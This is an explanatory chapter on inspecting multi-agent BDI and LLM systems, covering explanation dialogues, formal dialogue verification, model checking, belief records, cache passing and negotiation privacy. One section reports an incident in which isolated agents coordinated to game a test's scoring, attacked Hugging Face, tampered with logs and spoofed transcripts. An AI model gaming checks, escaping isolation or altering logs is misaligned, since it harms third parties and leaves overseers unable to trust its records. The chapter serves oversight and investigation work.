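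None of the hidden facts in these games was another player's belief. To train a probe to read nested beliefs, a designer would need examples in which the agents disagree. If the transport agent and the clinic agent had the same view of the bridge in every example, the probe could learn to read the transport agent's own belief and appear to be reading its belief about the clinic agent's. The error would show up only when the transport agent knew that the bridge was closed and the clinic agent hadn't heard.

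## Inspecting a dialogue through the record

Once tests have shown that the transport agent acts on its record, the clinic's manager can use the record to find out why the van ended up at a barrier. She can question the agent about its history or check what the agents said against a set of rules. If she has only the messages, she has to infer what the agents were trying to do.

### Asking the agent why

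The manager may learn very little from a complete and accurate list of what a BDI agent stored and did. Plans call other plans, and Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, say that following them can take about as much effort as debugging any other program. Their method requires the manager to already have some idea of what should have happened, and it looks for the point where her version of events differs from the agent's.

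Each version is a trace that lists the beliefs, the selected plan and the action at each moment. The two sides reveal entries through questions and answers rather than showing each other their whole traces, and each records what the other has asserted or denied. Suppose the van set off for the north bridge at ten, and the manager thinks the depot agent's closure notice reached the transport agent at five past nine.

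1. The manager asks why the agent sent the van north at ten.
2. The agent names the plan it had selected. The plan's conditions are that there is an order to deliver and that the north bridge is open.
3. She asks why it selected that plan.
4. The agent states the beliefs that met the conditions, and when it held them. It had believed since five to nine that there was an order, and since nine that the bridge was open.
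5. She accepts what it says about the order, but denies that it still believed the bridge was open after five past nine.
6. The agent asks why that belief ended.
7. She answers that the depot agent's notice arrived.

The agent's trace contains no such notice, so they have found where they differ. The manager can now ask whether the depot agent sent the notice, and to whom.

A dialogue can also end with a disagreement about the program itself. The manager may not know about the plan the agent names, perhaps because she has an old copy of the program, or she may think a different plan had priority. In one of Dennis and Oren's examples, a robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store, and a person asks why it didn't check the walls. The person thought the plan for walls came before the plan for barrels, but the robot's program gave them equal priority.

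Dennis and Oren prove that a participant always has a legal reply to an open question, and that every dialogue ends, because the answers refer to earlier and earlier moments until none are left. They also prove that if the two traces contain different actions at some moment, some dialogue will find a root cause, which will be a difference in plans, in priorities, or in what the agent perceived. A participant can look for the cause by asking "why" about every entry that conflicts with its own trace and accepting none of those entries.

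The proof covers differences between the two versions, so it doesn't cover a mistake that both share. If the manager had also believed the nurse, she and the agent would have agreed about every entry, and the dialogue would have revealed no error. One run may reveal only one of several differences. The method also assumes that both participants apply the program's rules correctly and forget nothing, which is hard for a person.

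In a system of several agents, the questioning stops too soon if an agent treats messages as things it perceived. The transport agent's explanation would then end with the clinic agent's message that the bridge was open, and the manager would have to question the clinic agent to learn why it sent that message. Dennis and Oren suggest extending the method to messages between agents but leave this to future work. In *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol that would let BDI agents request explanations from one another, but they had not yet implemented it.

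### Computing an explanation from what the agent did

The manager may have no version of her own to compare. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues) computes an answer directly from a time-stamped trace of an AgentSpeak agent's run. The trace contains the plans as the agent used them, with real names and times filled in. This matters when an agent runs the same plan many times, because an explanation based on the plan as written can't distinguish the run at nine from the run at ten.

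The answer to "why did you do this at ten?" is a set of dated factors:

- the goals that the agent was pursuing through the action
- the beliefs that met the conditions of the plan and the action, leaving out any that earlier steps had already guaranteed
- the conditions that ruled out alternative plans
- the preference that decided the matter, if several plans were possible.

If the manager asks why the agent did one thing rather than another, the program removes any factor that would have supported the alternative equally well. For example, if she asks why the van went north rather than south, the program removes the goal of delivering by noon, because the southern road would also have met it, but keeps the belief that the north bridge was open.

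The explanation mentions the cap of 150 euros only if the southern plan comes before the northern one in the program, because Jason checks the plans for a goal in order and takes the first one whose conditions hold. In that case, the agent rejected the southern plan because the cost exceeded the cap, and the explanation includes that failed condition. If the northern plan came first, the agent never checked the southern one, so the cap played no part in the choice. Someone who guessed the agent's reasons from a list of its beliefs would probably mention the cap in both cases.

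Winikoff and colleagues tried their program on a cleaning robot that had picked up some garbage at its second step. The program's explanation included the belief that there was garbage at that spot, the chain of goals that led to picking it up, and the failed condition of the plan for moving on. They translated the robot's trace by hand, although they had already built most of the software for recording one automatically. The case study shows that the method can work, but the method doesn't yet fully cover sending messages or plans that start when the agent gains or loses a belief, both of which agents in a dialogue use constantly.

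They also define two message types, AskWhy for requesting such explanations and TellWhy for giving them. The depot agent could use these to question the transport agent without going through the manager.

An explanation that helps a programmer may be of no use to the clinic. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, therefore build accounts of the same events at three levels. For the delivery, these might be:

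| Level | Intended reader | Account of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | Jason selected the plan `go_north` for the goal `deliver(medicine, clinic, noon)` and created an intention |
| Design | Designer of the agent | The agent had the goal of delivering by noon, believed that the bridge was open, and formed the intention to cross it |
| Domain | User or expert in the field | The van took the north road because the clinic had reported the bridge open |

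A logger attached to each agent records its events, and mapping rules combine these into events at the next level up. The program answers "why" differently at different levels. At the implementation level, it explains an event by the nearest goal within the same intention. At the design level, it explains an event by the nearest event that caused it, so a new intention explains an action and a new goal explains the intention.

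Yan and colleagues' prototype produces the developer's and designer's accounts for one agent at a time. The clinic's manager would need the domain account, but Yan and colleagues leave that and the interactions between agents to future work. For now, she would have to ask a developer to interpret the log.

These methods assume that the recorded plan produced the action. For an LLM agent, the manager would first have to check that assumption, for example with an edit test.

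### Checking what the agents said against rules

Sometimes the manager only needs to know whether an agent was allowed to say something, not why it said it. *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) proposes translating a dialogue into logic and checking it for contradictions. A verification agent either questions the LLM agent directly or observes its conversation with a person.

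1. Record the dialogue as moves. One move opens a topic, another asserts a conclusion together with its support, and a third closes the dialogue.
2. Turn each assertion into a rule. If the agent asserts q and gives p as its support, the rule is "if p, then q".
3. Write down the protocol, which covers who may make which move and when.
4. Write down the properties that the dialogue must have, such as safety requirements.
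5. Put all three together and test whether a contradiction follows.

The dialogue passes if:

`Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥`

Here `Σ_P` is the protocol, `Σ_D` is the set of rules taken from the dialogue, and `Σ_V` is the set of required properties. `⊬ ⊥` means that no contradiction follows from these three.

In Nieves and colleagues' example, the LLM agent asserts that p supports q, then that q supports r. The required properties include a ban on deriving r from p. Neither assertion breaks the ban by itself, but if p holds, the first gives q and the second then gives r, so the dialogue fails.

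For the delivery, let p be "the clinic agent reports the bridge open", q be "the bridge is open", and r be "the van may leave without a check with the depot". The owner's rule is that no single report is enough to send a van, so r must not follow from p. The transport agent might assert the step from p to q and the step from q to r twenty messages apart, and a person reading the transcript could easily accept both.

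A failed check shows that something is wrong but not what. Nieves and colleagues list the possible causes: an agent broke the protocol, its assertions are inconsistent, it violated a required property, or whoever wrote the property made it too strict. The manager can narrow down the cause by removing one item at a time and repeating the test. In the example, removing either assertion or the ban resolves the contradiction.

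Because the three moves do not include retraction, the check could raise false alarms. If the transport agent asserts at nine that the bridge is open and at half past ten that it is closed, the two statements contradict each other, even though the agent was right to correct itself. To avoid this, the rules would need times attached, or the verification agent could keep a commitment store. Like the logic check in the city simulation, this check can't catch a statement that is consistent but false.

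Nieves and colleagues published this in a conference track for speculative ideas and report no experiment. They name translating real LLM output into formal moves as an open problem, and it may well be the hardest part. Under a strict test, the small models used in ChatBDI got the exact content of a sentence right only about a quarter of the time. A checker working from mistranslated assertions could report contradictions the agents never made and miss real ones.

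An LLM agent may also give different answers to the same question. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) addresses a related problem and describes an investigator agent that questions a system whose workings it can't see. In the paper's example, a film recommender must recommend films from at least ten genres when the input is an independent action film directed by a woman. Average results could hide a group of films for which this policy fails, so the investigator treats two similar inputs with conflicting results as arguments that attack each other, and checks whether the policy survives. The manager could likewise give the transport agent several almost identical deliveries and look for pairs in which it follows the owner's rule once and breaks it once.

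### Checking dialogues that haven't happened yet

A program that passes a check on one dialogue may still fail on the next. Model checking covers every dialogue that the program could have within a model of its surroundings. Huget and Wooldridge applied it to agents' messages. Model checking suits BDI programs because their plans and beliefs are explicit. Nieves and colleagues cite several uses of formal verification in interactive systems, including a 2017 study, by a team that included Dennis, of autonomous vehicles driving in a platoon, or convoy.

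A small invented model of the transport agent illustrates such a check. The agent's record has three possible entries for the bridge (open, closed or unknown), two for the order (active or cancelled), four for the van's position and three for the intended road (north, south or none), so there are at most 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 states. The checker starts from the agent's initial state, runs the program one step for each message that could arrive, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no new states. In each state, it tests a rule such as "the agent never sends the van over a bridge it believes is closed".

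A computer can check 72 states almost instantly, but each extra road with its own three-valued entry triples that number. Ten more roads would allow up to 72 × 3¹⁰ states, or about 4.3 million. The program may be unable to reach many of these, and designers can often leave out details that don't affect the rule. But a model that included the full text of every message would be far too large to search this way.

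If the rule fails, the checker can return the sequence of messages that led to the failure, which shows a developer what to fix. If the rule holds, it holds for every sequence in the model, including those that appear in no old transcript. The manager would still need to choose the rule carefully. The agent that sent the van to the barrier never broke the rule about closed bridges, because it believed that the bridge was open. A rule requiring two independent reports would have caught the problem.

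For a hybrid like ChatBDI, the designer could have the checker assume that the language model may add any belief at any time. The result would cover how the BDI program responds to mistranslations, but not how often they happen. There is much less to check in an agent that is only a prompt and a language model. Nieves and colleagues point out that such an agent's behaviour depends on the structure of the whole conversation, while earlier verification work generally assumed a task whose state an observer could see.

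### Inferring motives from a very large log

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had been doing and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the research nonprofit that published the report, and Greenblatt joined them under contract from Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

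Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The investigators also had written reasoning from the agents, but they still had to infer the agents' goals from what the agents wrote, which is harder than looking up a stored goal and the reason for it.

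They concluded that the agents had set out to get round the test's automated scoring, not to attack the company. Many of the agents believed that their assigned tasks were impossible. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring system. In BDI terms, the attack was a means to another goal. Blocking access to one company would leave the agents with the same goal and a reason to look for another target.

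Messages are good evidence of who gave work to whom. Shivam reports that one agent issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and that nine agents in a sample of 30 had received work traceable to it. If the sample was random, the true share of agents who received such work could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The investigators could therefore be confident that this agent was influential, but much less sure how far its influence reached.

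Motives are harder to establish. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, then tried to delay, and apparently became convinced to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. The log alone can't show whether the agent put the group first or was justifying a decision it had already made.

The investigators' report, as quoted by Mother Jones, called a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available. They instead relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They didn't notice the model lying about its findings, but they weren't confident they would have detected a lie. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the model, though he thinks this will probably change.

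Wijk told The Indian Express, for *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. This is a serious weakness for questions about motives, because the most persuasive statement of an agent's motive is likely to be the agent's own.

The log itself was not entirely reliable either. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, reports that 7% of the examined transcripts were spoofed. The Indian Express also reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it to one week, although the agents had been active for two months. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing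 important to their conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further and establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. A log can help answer the first two questions. Investigators would have to run the agent again in other circumstances to answer the third, and they would need access to the developer's training data and methods to answer the fourth.

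Anyone who has to read a log of this size can guard against some of these problems.

1. Write down rival explanations before reading, and what each would lead the agents to write or do. For the transport agent, one might be that it believed the bridge was open, and another that it knew otherwise and wanted to keep the job.
2. Compare the messages with records that the agents couldn't alter, such as the vans' own location data.
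3. Have people read and label a random sample without seeing the model's labels.
4. Have a language model label the whole log, preferably one unrelated to the agents, and compare its labels with theirs.
5. Check a sample of the messages that the model passed over as well as those it flagged.

The last step, checking a sample of the messages the model didn't flag, is easy to skip but can change the result substantially. Suppose a model flags 2,000 of 70,000 messages as showing an intention to deceive. People check 200 of the flagged messages and agree about 150, so about 1,500 of the 2,000 are probably correct. They also check 200 of the other 68,000 and find four that the model missed. That rate implies about 1,360 missed messages in the whole log, so the model found only about half of the deceptive messages. With a sample this small, the number missed could be as low as 500 or as high as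 3,400.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

Researchers have tested explanations of BDI agents on people since at least 2010, when Broekens, Harbers and colleagues published a user evaluation. They have mostly studied which kinds of explanation people prefer. Winikoff and colleagues report that, in the studies closest to their own, people liked explanations in terms of beliefs, desires and valuings, especially valuings. For the transport agent, a valuing would be "I preferred the north road because it was cheaper". Winikoff also worked on those earlier studies. The most recent one found that explanations of why an agent did one thing rather than another supported trust and understanding better than full explanations did.

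That is encouraging for a method that leaves things out, since a full account of a plan with many subgoals can be very long. But a person may prefer an explanation, or trust an agent more after reading it, without getting better at noticing the agent's mistakes. If the transport agent had relied on a bad report, an explanation that increased the manager's trust in the agent could even make her less likely to check.

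There is less evidence for the newer inspection methods. Dennis and Oren expected their dialogues to improve people's understanding but hadn't tested this. Two programs generated their sample dialogues, including the lines attributed to a human. The researchers chose examples that made intuitive sense from a larger set, many of which wandered. METR's investigation showed that people can learn a good deal about LLM agents from a log, but nobody ran a second investigation with a better record for comparison. None of this work tests whether inspectors find more faults in LLM agents, or find them faster, when they have a record of beliefs and goals.

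Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could plant a fault in each dialogue, such as a reversed belief, a goal the agent should have dropped or a false assertion. One group of inspectors would get only the transcript, another would get the transcript and the record, and a third would get both and could also ask the agent for its reasons. The researchers would measure how many faults each group found, how long they took and how often they blamed a correct entry. If 50% of inspectors found the fault from the transcript alone and 70% found it with the record, a study with one dialogue per person would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of the planted faults should be in the record itself, because an inspector who trusts a wrong record may do worse than one who has only the messages.

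## Counting the cost in computation, errors and upkeep

Before building a record, a designer can estimate how many tokens it will use. Suppose five LLM agents exchange 40 messages about a delivery, and the other four agents read each one. Assume that extracting the beliefs from a message takes 600 tokens, counting the instructions, the vocabulary, the message and the model's answer. If every reader does its own extraction, the total is 40 × 4 × 600 = 96,000 tokens. If a shared component extracts each message's beliefs once and passes them to all four readers, the total is 40 × 600 = 24,000. The designer can then replace these assumed figures with measurements from a few real dialogues.

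If a shared component records "no longer open" as "open", all four agents receive the same false entry and have nothing to check it against. Four separate extractions might disagree and so reveal the error, although four copies of one model will often make the same mistake. One compromise is to have a different model reread only the messages that could change a decision. If that is one message in ten, the second reading adds 2,400 tokens. The shared component should also store only what the sender claimed, such as `said(clinic, open(north_bridge))`, so that each agent can still decide whether to believe it.

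The tally leaves out nested beliefs, which multiply with each level of nesting, and the computation needed to check updates. In EB-MAS, Li and colleagues limit that computation by checking the group's influence only when a belief is about to change. The check covers only the agents that contributed to the change, for example by sending a message or sharing memory.

### When Walker's agents gained by repeating themselves

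Tokens are only one way to measure effort. In the mid-1990s Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, charged simulated agents for talking, remembering and inferring. Two agents had to agree on four pieces of furniture for each room of a two-room house. Each owned 12 pieces, worth 10 to 56 points, and both knew all the values. The pair's performance was:

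`value of the plan - (c × messages + i × inferences + r × retrievals)`

Here c, i and r are the effort needed to send a message, draw an inference and retrieve a belief from memory. An agent could search only the part of its memory near its latest entries. Walker compared small, medium and large search ranges, running 200 simulated dialogues for each.

Some agents only made proposals, while others also told their partner something it already knew, such as the value of the proposed rug. About 12% of the utterances in Walker's recordings of a financial advice programme were redundant in this sense. The simulations tested when this seemingly wasteful repetition was worthwhile.

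| Task | What agents repeated | Effect when all processing was free | Effect when each message cost 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnish the house | Value of the proposed item | None | Worse with small and large memories |
| Furnish it, agreeing on the reasons for each choice | Value of the proposed item | Better with every memory size | Better with small and medium memories, worse with large |
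| Match colours across the two rooms | An earlier agreement | Better with every memory size | Better with every memory size |

In the first task, repeating the value did help agents with medium memories when retrieval took the most effort, because they no longer had to search for it. Contrary to Walker's expectation, it did not help agents with small memories when processing took no effort, because the repeated fact displaced others they needed to think of alternatives.

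Some agents instead stated a consequence, for example that they no longer had the green rug after agreeing to use it. In the basic task, this hurt agents with small memories but helped those with large ones, which otherwise tended to retrieve old entries recording that they still had the rug. When a single impossible step made the whole plan worthless, stating the consequence also helped agents with medium memories.

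LLM agents don't forget in the way that Walker's agents did, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over. Walker's reason for having agents agree on why a plan was chosen still applies to the delivery. If the depot agent accepted the northern road only because it was cheap, it may not realize that a closure notice affects the plan. The transport agent should send an extra message explaining its reason when another agent will have to react if that reason no longer holds.

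### Passing internal states instead of text

The opposite approach is to avoid written messages. When LLM agents communicate in text, the sender's model generates a message token by token, and the receiver's model then has to process it. *Beyond tokens*, a 2026 survey, counts 18 methods for passing internal representations instead. Many of them pass the key-value (KV) cache, which holds the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer and reuses as it generates more text.

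*Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how agent A can pass its cache to agent B.

1. Agent A processes its text, which fills its cache.
2. A program joins this cache, at every layer, to the cache for B's instructions.
3. It renumbers the positions so that the two caches form one sequence.
4. Agent B generates its answer from the joined cache, without a written message from A.

This is simplest when both agents use the same model architecture. Different models need some way to translate because, according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), their internal features are broadly comparable but don't match exactly layer by layer.

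*KVMARK* (2026) reports that LatentMAS, a 2025 system, was consistently more accurate than text-based systems on mathematics, commonsense and coding tests, with no extra training. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that passing caches cut the wait for the receiver's first token by a factor of up to 12.2. It also reports that a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, given the cache of an eight-billion-parameter one, beat the larger model working alone on all four benchmarks.

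*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) compared its method with text messages and with Cache-to-Cache, an earlier way of passing caches. When receivers did not have the sender's context, the method did better than both in 33 of 36 combinations of task and Qwen3 model. The paper also tested three agents on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. A receiver that combined caches from two separately processed documents answered more accurately than one that received text messages, or even one that received all the documents directly.

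*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites two studies that give reason for caution about internal communication. In a controlled study by Wenzel, internal communication matched text but never beat it. An audit by Zhang and Emu showed that high overall accuracy doesn't prove that the internal message contributed anything, since the receiver may have solved the problem alone. A designer can test whether the message contributed by substituting a cache from an unrelated dialogue and seeing whether accuracy falls.

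Passing a cache instead of a written message saves the message's tokens but moves far more data. A model with 36 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and two bytes per number needs 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes of cache per token. That is about 147 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, while the same text takes a few kilobytes. *KVMARK* describes a method that keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions, and *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents can send a selection of the cache and largely keep their performance.

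The clinic's manager would lose the messages, and a program would have nothing from which to build a commitment store. She could save the caches, but she would need something like a probe to interpret them. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that could help her establish that nobody had altered a cache, but not what the cache meant. The agents could also write her a summary, but this self-report might differ from what the cache conveyed. A designer who wants the speed could let agents pass caches while they prepare an answer together, and require text wherever an agent makes a claim or promise to someone else.

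### Errors that survive from turn to turn

Relying completely on a written record has its own weakness. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that wrote down their beliefs after each step and chose their next action from that text, without seeing the earlier history. Each step takes two model calls, one to update the beliefs and one to act. The five tasks included the word game Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and diagnosing a customer's problem through questions and instructions.

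When agents had only their written beliefs, success was lower than for agents that could read the full history, by up to 50% with DeepSeek V3, 58% with DeepSeek R1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Omissions or errors in the written beliefs were often the cause. One agent falsely assumed that the secret code had no repeated digits, and others "remembered" events that had never happened. Agents kept such errors until a new observation contradicted them, and by then they might have too few turns left. Agents with both the beliefs and the full history generally did better than those with the beliefs alone.

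Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but small error rates add up when an agent rewrites its whole record every turn. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of corrupting a particular entry, and nothing corrects it, the chance that the entry is wrong after 40 rewrites is 1 - 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A program that changes only the entries a message affects avoids most of this risk.

Training can also help. In a collaborative coding task, Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a model for beliefs that could be used to reconstruct the earlier information, and its gap with a model that had the full history shrank from 21% to 8%.

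Errors also become harder to correct as agents build on them. In her study of radio calls, Walker points out that if a listener delays an objection, the speakers may add the disputed belief and its consequences to the common ground, and then have to revise many beliefs at once. If the depot agent mentions the closure notice immediately, the transport agent has one entry to reconsider. If the depot agent waits half an hour, the transport agent may also have to revise the route, the cost, the arrival time and whatever the clinic agent planned around them.

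### Keeping the vocabulary up to date

A fixed vocabulary discards detail even when the translator makes no mistakes. "The bridge is open", "it's open until two" and "it's open one lane at a time" could all become `open(north_bridge)`. Whether this matters depends on what the agents will do. For example, the closing time matters to a van that leaves at two but not to one that crosses at half past ten. The designer can sample the dropped details, check whether each would have changed a plan, and add terms only for those that would.

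Even a small vocabulary takes work to design. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents make better decisions when they can consult an explicit belief about their surroundings. The researchers wrote the possible states and update rules by hand for simple text-based games, and they don't present handwritten models as a scalable solution.

Suppose the transport company buys a heavy lorry, and `open(Road)` has to become `open(Road, Vehicle)`. A developer must change the translator's vocabulary, every plan that mentions an open road, and the tests. The old entries don't specify a vehicle. Converting them to "open to all vehicles" would add claims that nobody made, so the developer should mark the vehicle as unspecified and label each entry with its vocabulary version.

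EB-MAS lets a language model do some of this work. When a message contains a new concept, the model can propose adding a belief to the graph, changing the links between beliefs, or merging two beliefs. But an attacker can exploit this process. In the financial example Li and colleagues simulated, the manipulative message leads the model to propose merging the user's loss with a flattering belief about the user's identity. Changes to the vocabulary therefore need the same checks as changes to beliefs, and an inspector needs a copy of the graph as it stood at the time.

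This upkeep can cost more than the tokens. If the company adds three terms a month, and each takes a developer two hours at 60 euros an hour, the upkeep costs 4,320 euros a year. At 2 euros per million tokens, separate extraction by all four readers costs about 19 cents per dialogue, so the company would need 22,500 dialogues a year to spend as much on extraction.

### Why BDI programs are hard to test

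If a BDI program acts on the record, the designer also has to test its plans. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the paths through a goal-plan tree, which links each goal to the plans that could achieve it and each plan to its subgoals. They concluded that BDI programs are hard to test. They were surprised to find that failure handling, which lets an agent try another plan when one fails, affected the count much more than the other factors they examined.

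A small invented program illustrates why. The transport agent has two plans for a delivery, and each plan has two subgoals, booking a van and driving it. There are two ways to do each subgoal, and either can succeed or fail. If the agent stops at the first failure, the delivery has 20 possible paths.

If the agent can try its options in either order and tries the remaining one after a failure, each subgoal can succeed in four ways and fail in two. A plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways and fail in 2 + 4 × 2 = 10. The delivery can therefore succeed in 2 × 16 + 2 × 10 × 16 = 352 ways and fail in 2 × 10 × 10 = 200.

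| Goal | Paths if the agent stops at a failure | Paths if it tries the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Book the van | 4 | 6 |
| Make a delivery | 20 | 552 |
| Make two deliveries, with two plans for doing so | 344 | About 27 billion |

Nobody can run the 27 billion tests needed to cover every path, but that is a very demanding standard. The program for one delivery contains ten plans, counting the two ways to do each subgoal. Making each plan succeed once and fail once takes at most 20 runs, although this would miss faults that appear only after a particular sequence of failures. Model checking may find some of those faults, because many paths pass through the same states.

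Replacing the BDI program with a language model wouldn't remove the problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that an AI agent's range of possible behaviour also grows rapidly as its task gets longer. According to the paper, specifying which behaviour is correct is even harder. An explicit record can help with that, since a tester can write rules that refer to what the agent believes.

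### When a record pays for itself

A record can also save work. CoBel-World's agents used theirs to avoid sending needless messages. In tests by Lidayan and colleagues, writing down beliefs cut DeepSeek R1's reasoning tokens per step by 24%, despite the extra call, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 48%. DeepSeek R1 used fewer because it no longer had to work out the situation again before acting.

A record saves the most when it replaces a long transcript. Suppose each message in the delivery dialogue has 60 tokens, and an agent without a record rereads the whole transcript before it writes. An agent with a record reads 300 tokens of entries instead. Including the 600 tokens per extraction, the totals are:

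| Messages | Rereading the transcript | One shared extraction | Four separate extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11,400 | 18,000 | 54,000 |
| 40 | 46,800 | 36,000 | 108,000 |
| 200 | 1,194,000 | 180,000 | 540,000 |

With these figures, shared extraction uses fewer tokens than rereading the transcript once the dialogue passes 31 messages, and separate extraction does once it passes 91. The real thresholds may be higher, because a model that keeps its cache between turns can reread old text with little computation. The entries may also grow. In tests by Lidayan and colleagues, the written beliefs averaged 21 to 52% of the history's length by step 20, depending on the model. But in two games, Gemini 2.5 Pro copied every answer, and its beliefs became longer than the history. An agent that never rereads the transcript is also more exposed to old errors, so it should be able to look up the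 original messages when entries conflict.

For most companies, the main saving would probably come from avoiding mistakes. At 90 euros per wasted trip, a company with 10,000 deliveries a year recovers the cost of shared extraction and vocabulary upkeep if the record prevents 54 wasted trips, or about one per 185 deliveries. For a company with 500 deliveries a year, the record would have to prevent 49, or almost one per ten deliveries. A company that small might do better to keep its transcripts and extract beliefs only from the dialogues that go wrong, although entries written afterwards can't show what the agents relied on at the time.

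## Deciding who may see an agent's beliefs and goals

A record can also cost its owner money if the wrong party reads it. Suppose the transport agent's van breaks down and the agent has to hire one from another company's agent. Fuel and a driver will cost 50 euros, so the cap of 150 leaves at most 100 for the van. Supplying the van costs the hire company 60. If the agents split the difference and settle on 80, each side gains 20. A hire agent that could read the transport agent's limit could ask for 99 instead. The hire company would then gain 39 and the transport company 1.

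The two companies together gain 40 euros at either price, so reading the limit only shifts 19 euros from one to the other. If an auditor reads the same entry a week later and keeps it to herself, the split doesn't change. The owner can therefore let the auditor read the entry but refuse the other company.

| Audience | What it needs | What wider access could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents | Claims, promises and changes of plan that affect their own work | The owner's bargaining position |
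| Operator or auditor | The private record, with sources and times | Trade secrets and personal data, if the reader passes them on |
| Public | Evidence that someone independent checks the agents, and how often they fail | The privacy of people in the record, and information useful to attackers |

An agent can be inspectable even if only one trusted auditor may read its record.

### What a secret limit protects

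In *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010) explain that negotiators are reluctant to reveal a reservation price (the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept) because doing so can weaken their position. Some game-theoretic models avoid the problem by assuming that all agents honestly reveal what they know before they bargain. Pasquier and colleagues object that this could take far too many messages and that agents may have reasons to lie.

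Secrecy can also prevent a deal that would benefit both agents. If the transport agent claims it can't go above 75 euros, the hire agent claims it can't go below 85, and neither backs down, they lose a deal worth a combined 40 euros to them.

Even a sealed record doesn't keep the limit completely secret, because an agent's offers and refusals reveal something about it. Pasquier and colleagues describe a method by Zeng and Sycara in which an agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate the other side's limit, or reservation price, from its offers. Suppose the hire agent thinks the transport agent's limit is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 euros. It asks for 90 and the transport agent refuses. A buyer with a limit of 80 would always refuse. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 would refuse half the time in the hope of a better price, and one with a limit of 120 a quarter of the time. The probabilities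 become 57%, 29% and 14%, and the hire agent's average estimate falls from 100 euros to about 91. If the transport agent had accepted, the hire agent would have learned that the limit was at least 90 and could have used that the next time they met.

### Revealing the goal behind a request

An agent can reveal why it wants something without revealing what it would pay. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) gives the example of two children fighting over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel so that the teacher will slip on it. Once they explain their reasons, one can take the fruit and the other the peel. Interest-based negotiation lets software agents do the same by discussing the goals behind their requests as well as the requests themselves.

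In an example from Pasquier and colleagues, a buyer wants to rent a car for four days but can't afford the seller's lowest price of $300, so the talks fail. In another version, the seller asks what the car is for, learns that the buyer is going to a conference in Sydney, and points out that flying would be cheaper. They agree on a ticket for $250. If the seller makes $100 on the ticket, it gains as much as it would have from renting out the car at its opening price of $400.

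The delivery could go the same way. With the bridge closed, the southern road costs 160 euros, so the transport agent has to decline. The clinic agent then says it needs two doses for a patient at noon and can wait until evening for the rest. A motorcycle courier can take the two doses for 40 euros, and a van already going south in the evening can take the box for 60. The total is 100 euros, and the transport agent doesn't have to mention its cap.

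An agent can have this conversation only if the record includes its reasons. Rahwan and colleagues list four kinds of support for a goal: the higher goals it serves, the agent's role, the beliefs that justify it, and the subgoals needed to achieve it. Another agent can question any of these. For example, it could point out that the patient has cancelled, which removes the higher goal, or that there is no courier, which means a subgoal has failed.

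They also warn against treating goals like beliefs. An agent can show that another's belief is false, but it can only show that a goal is unachievable, useless or unsupported. The same reasons can support two incompatible goals without any error. For example, a customer may want to fly with Emirates because it is cheap and has good service, and with Qantas for the same reasons. These goals are alternatives, so a program that checks a record for contradictions should not report them as an error.

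### When exchanging goals helped

In *On the benefits of exploiting underlying goals in argument-based negotiation*, Rahwan, Pasquier and colleagues formally compare the deals that agents can reach in this way with those they can reach by exchanging offers. Pasquier and colleagues then tested the idea in simulations. Each agent had four alternative plans and misjudged the value of the other's resources by -70% to +70%. In some negotiations the agents could only bargain, while in others an agent could also "reframe" by asking about the goal behind a request and suggesting a plan it believed was cheaper. The researchers ran 84,100 matched pairs of negotiations, with and without reframing, in each of three settings.

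| Setting | Agent | Change in goals achieved with reframing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller, buyer overestimates values | Buyer | 0 |
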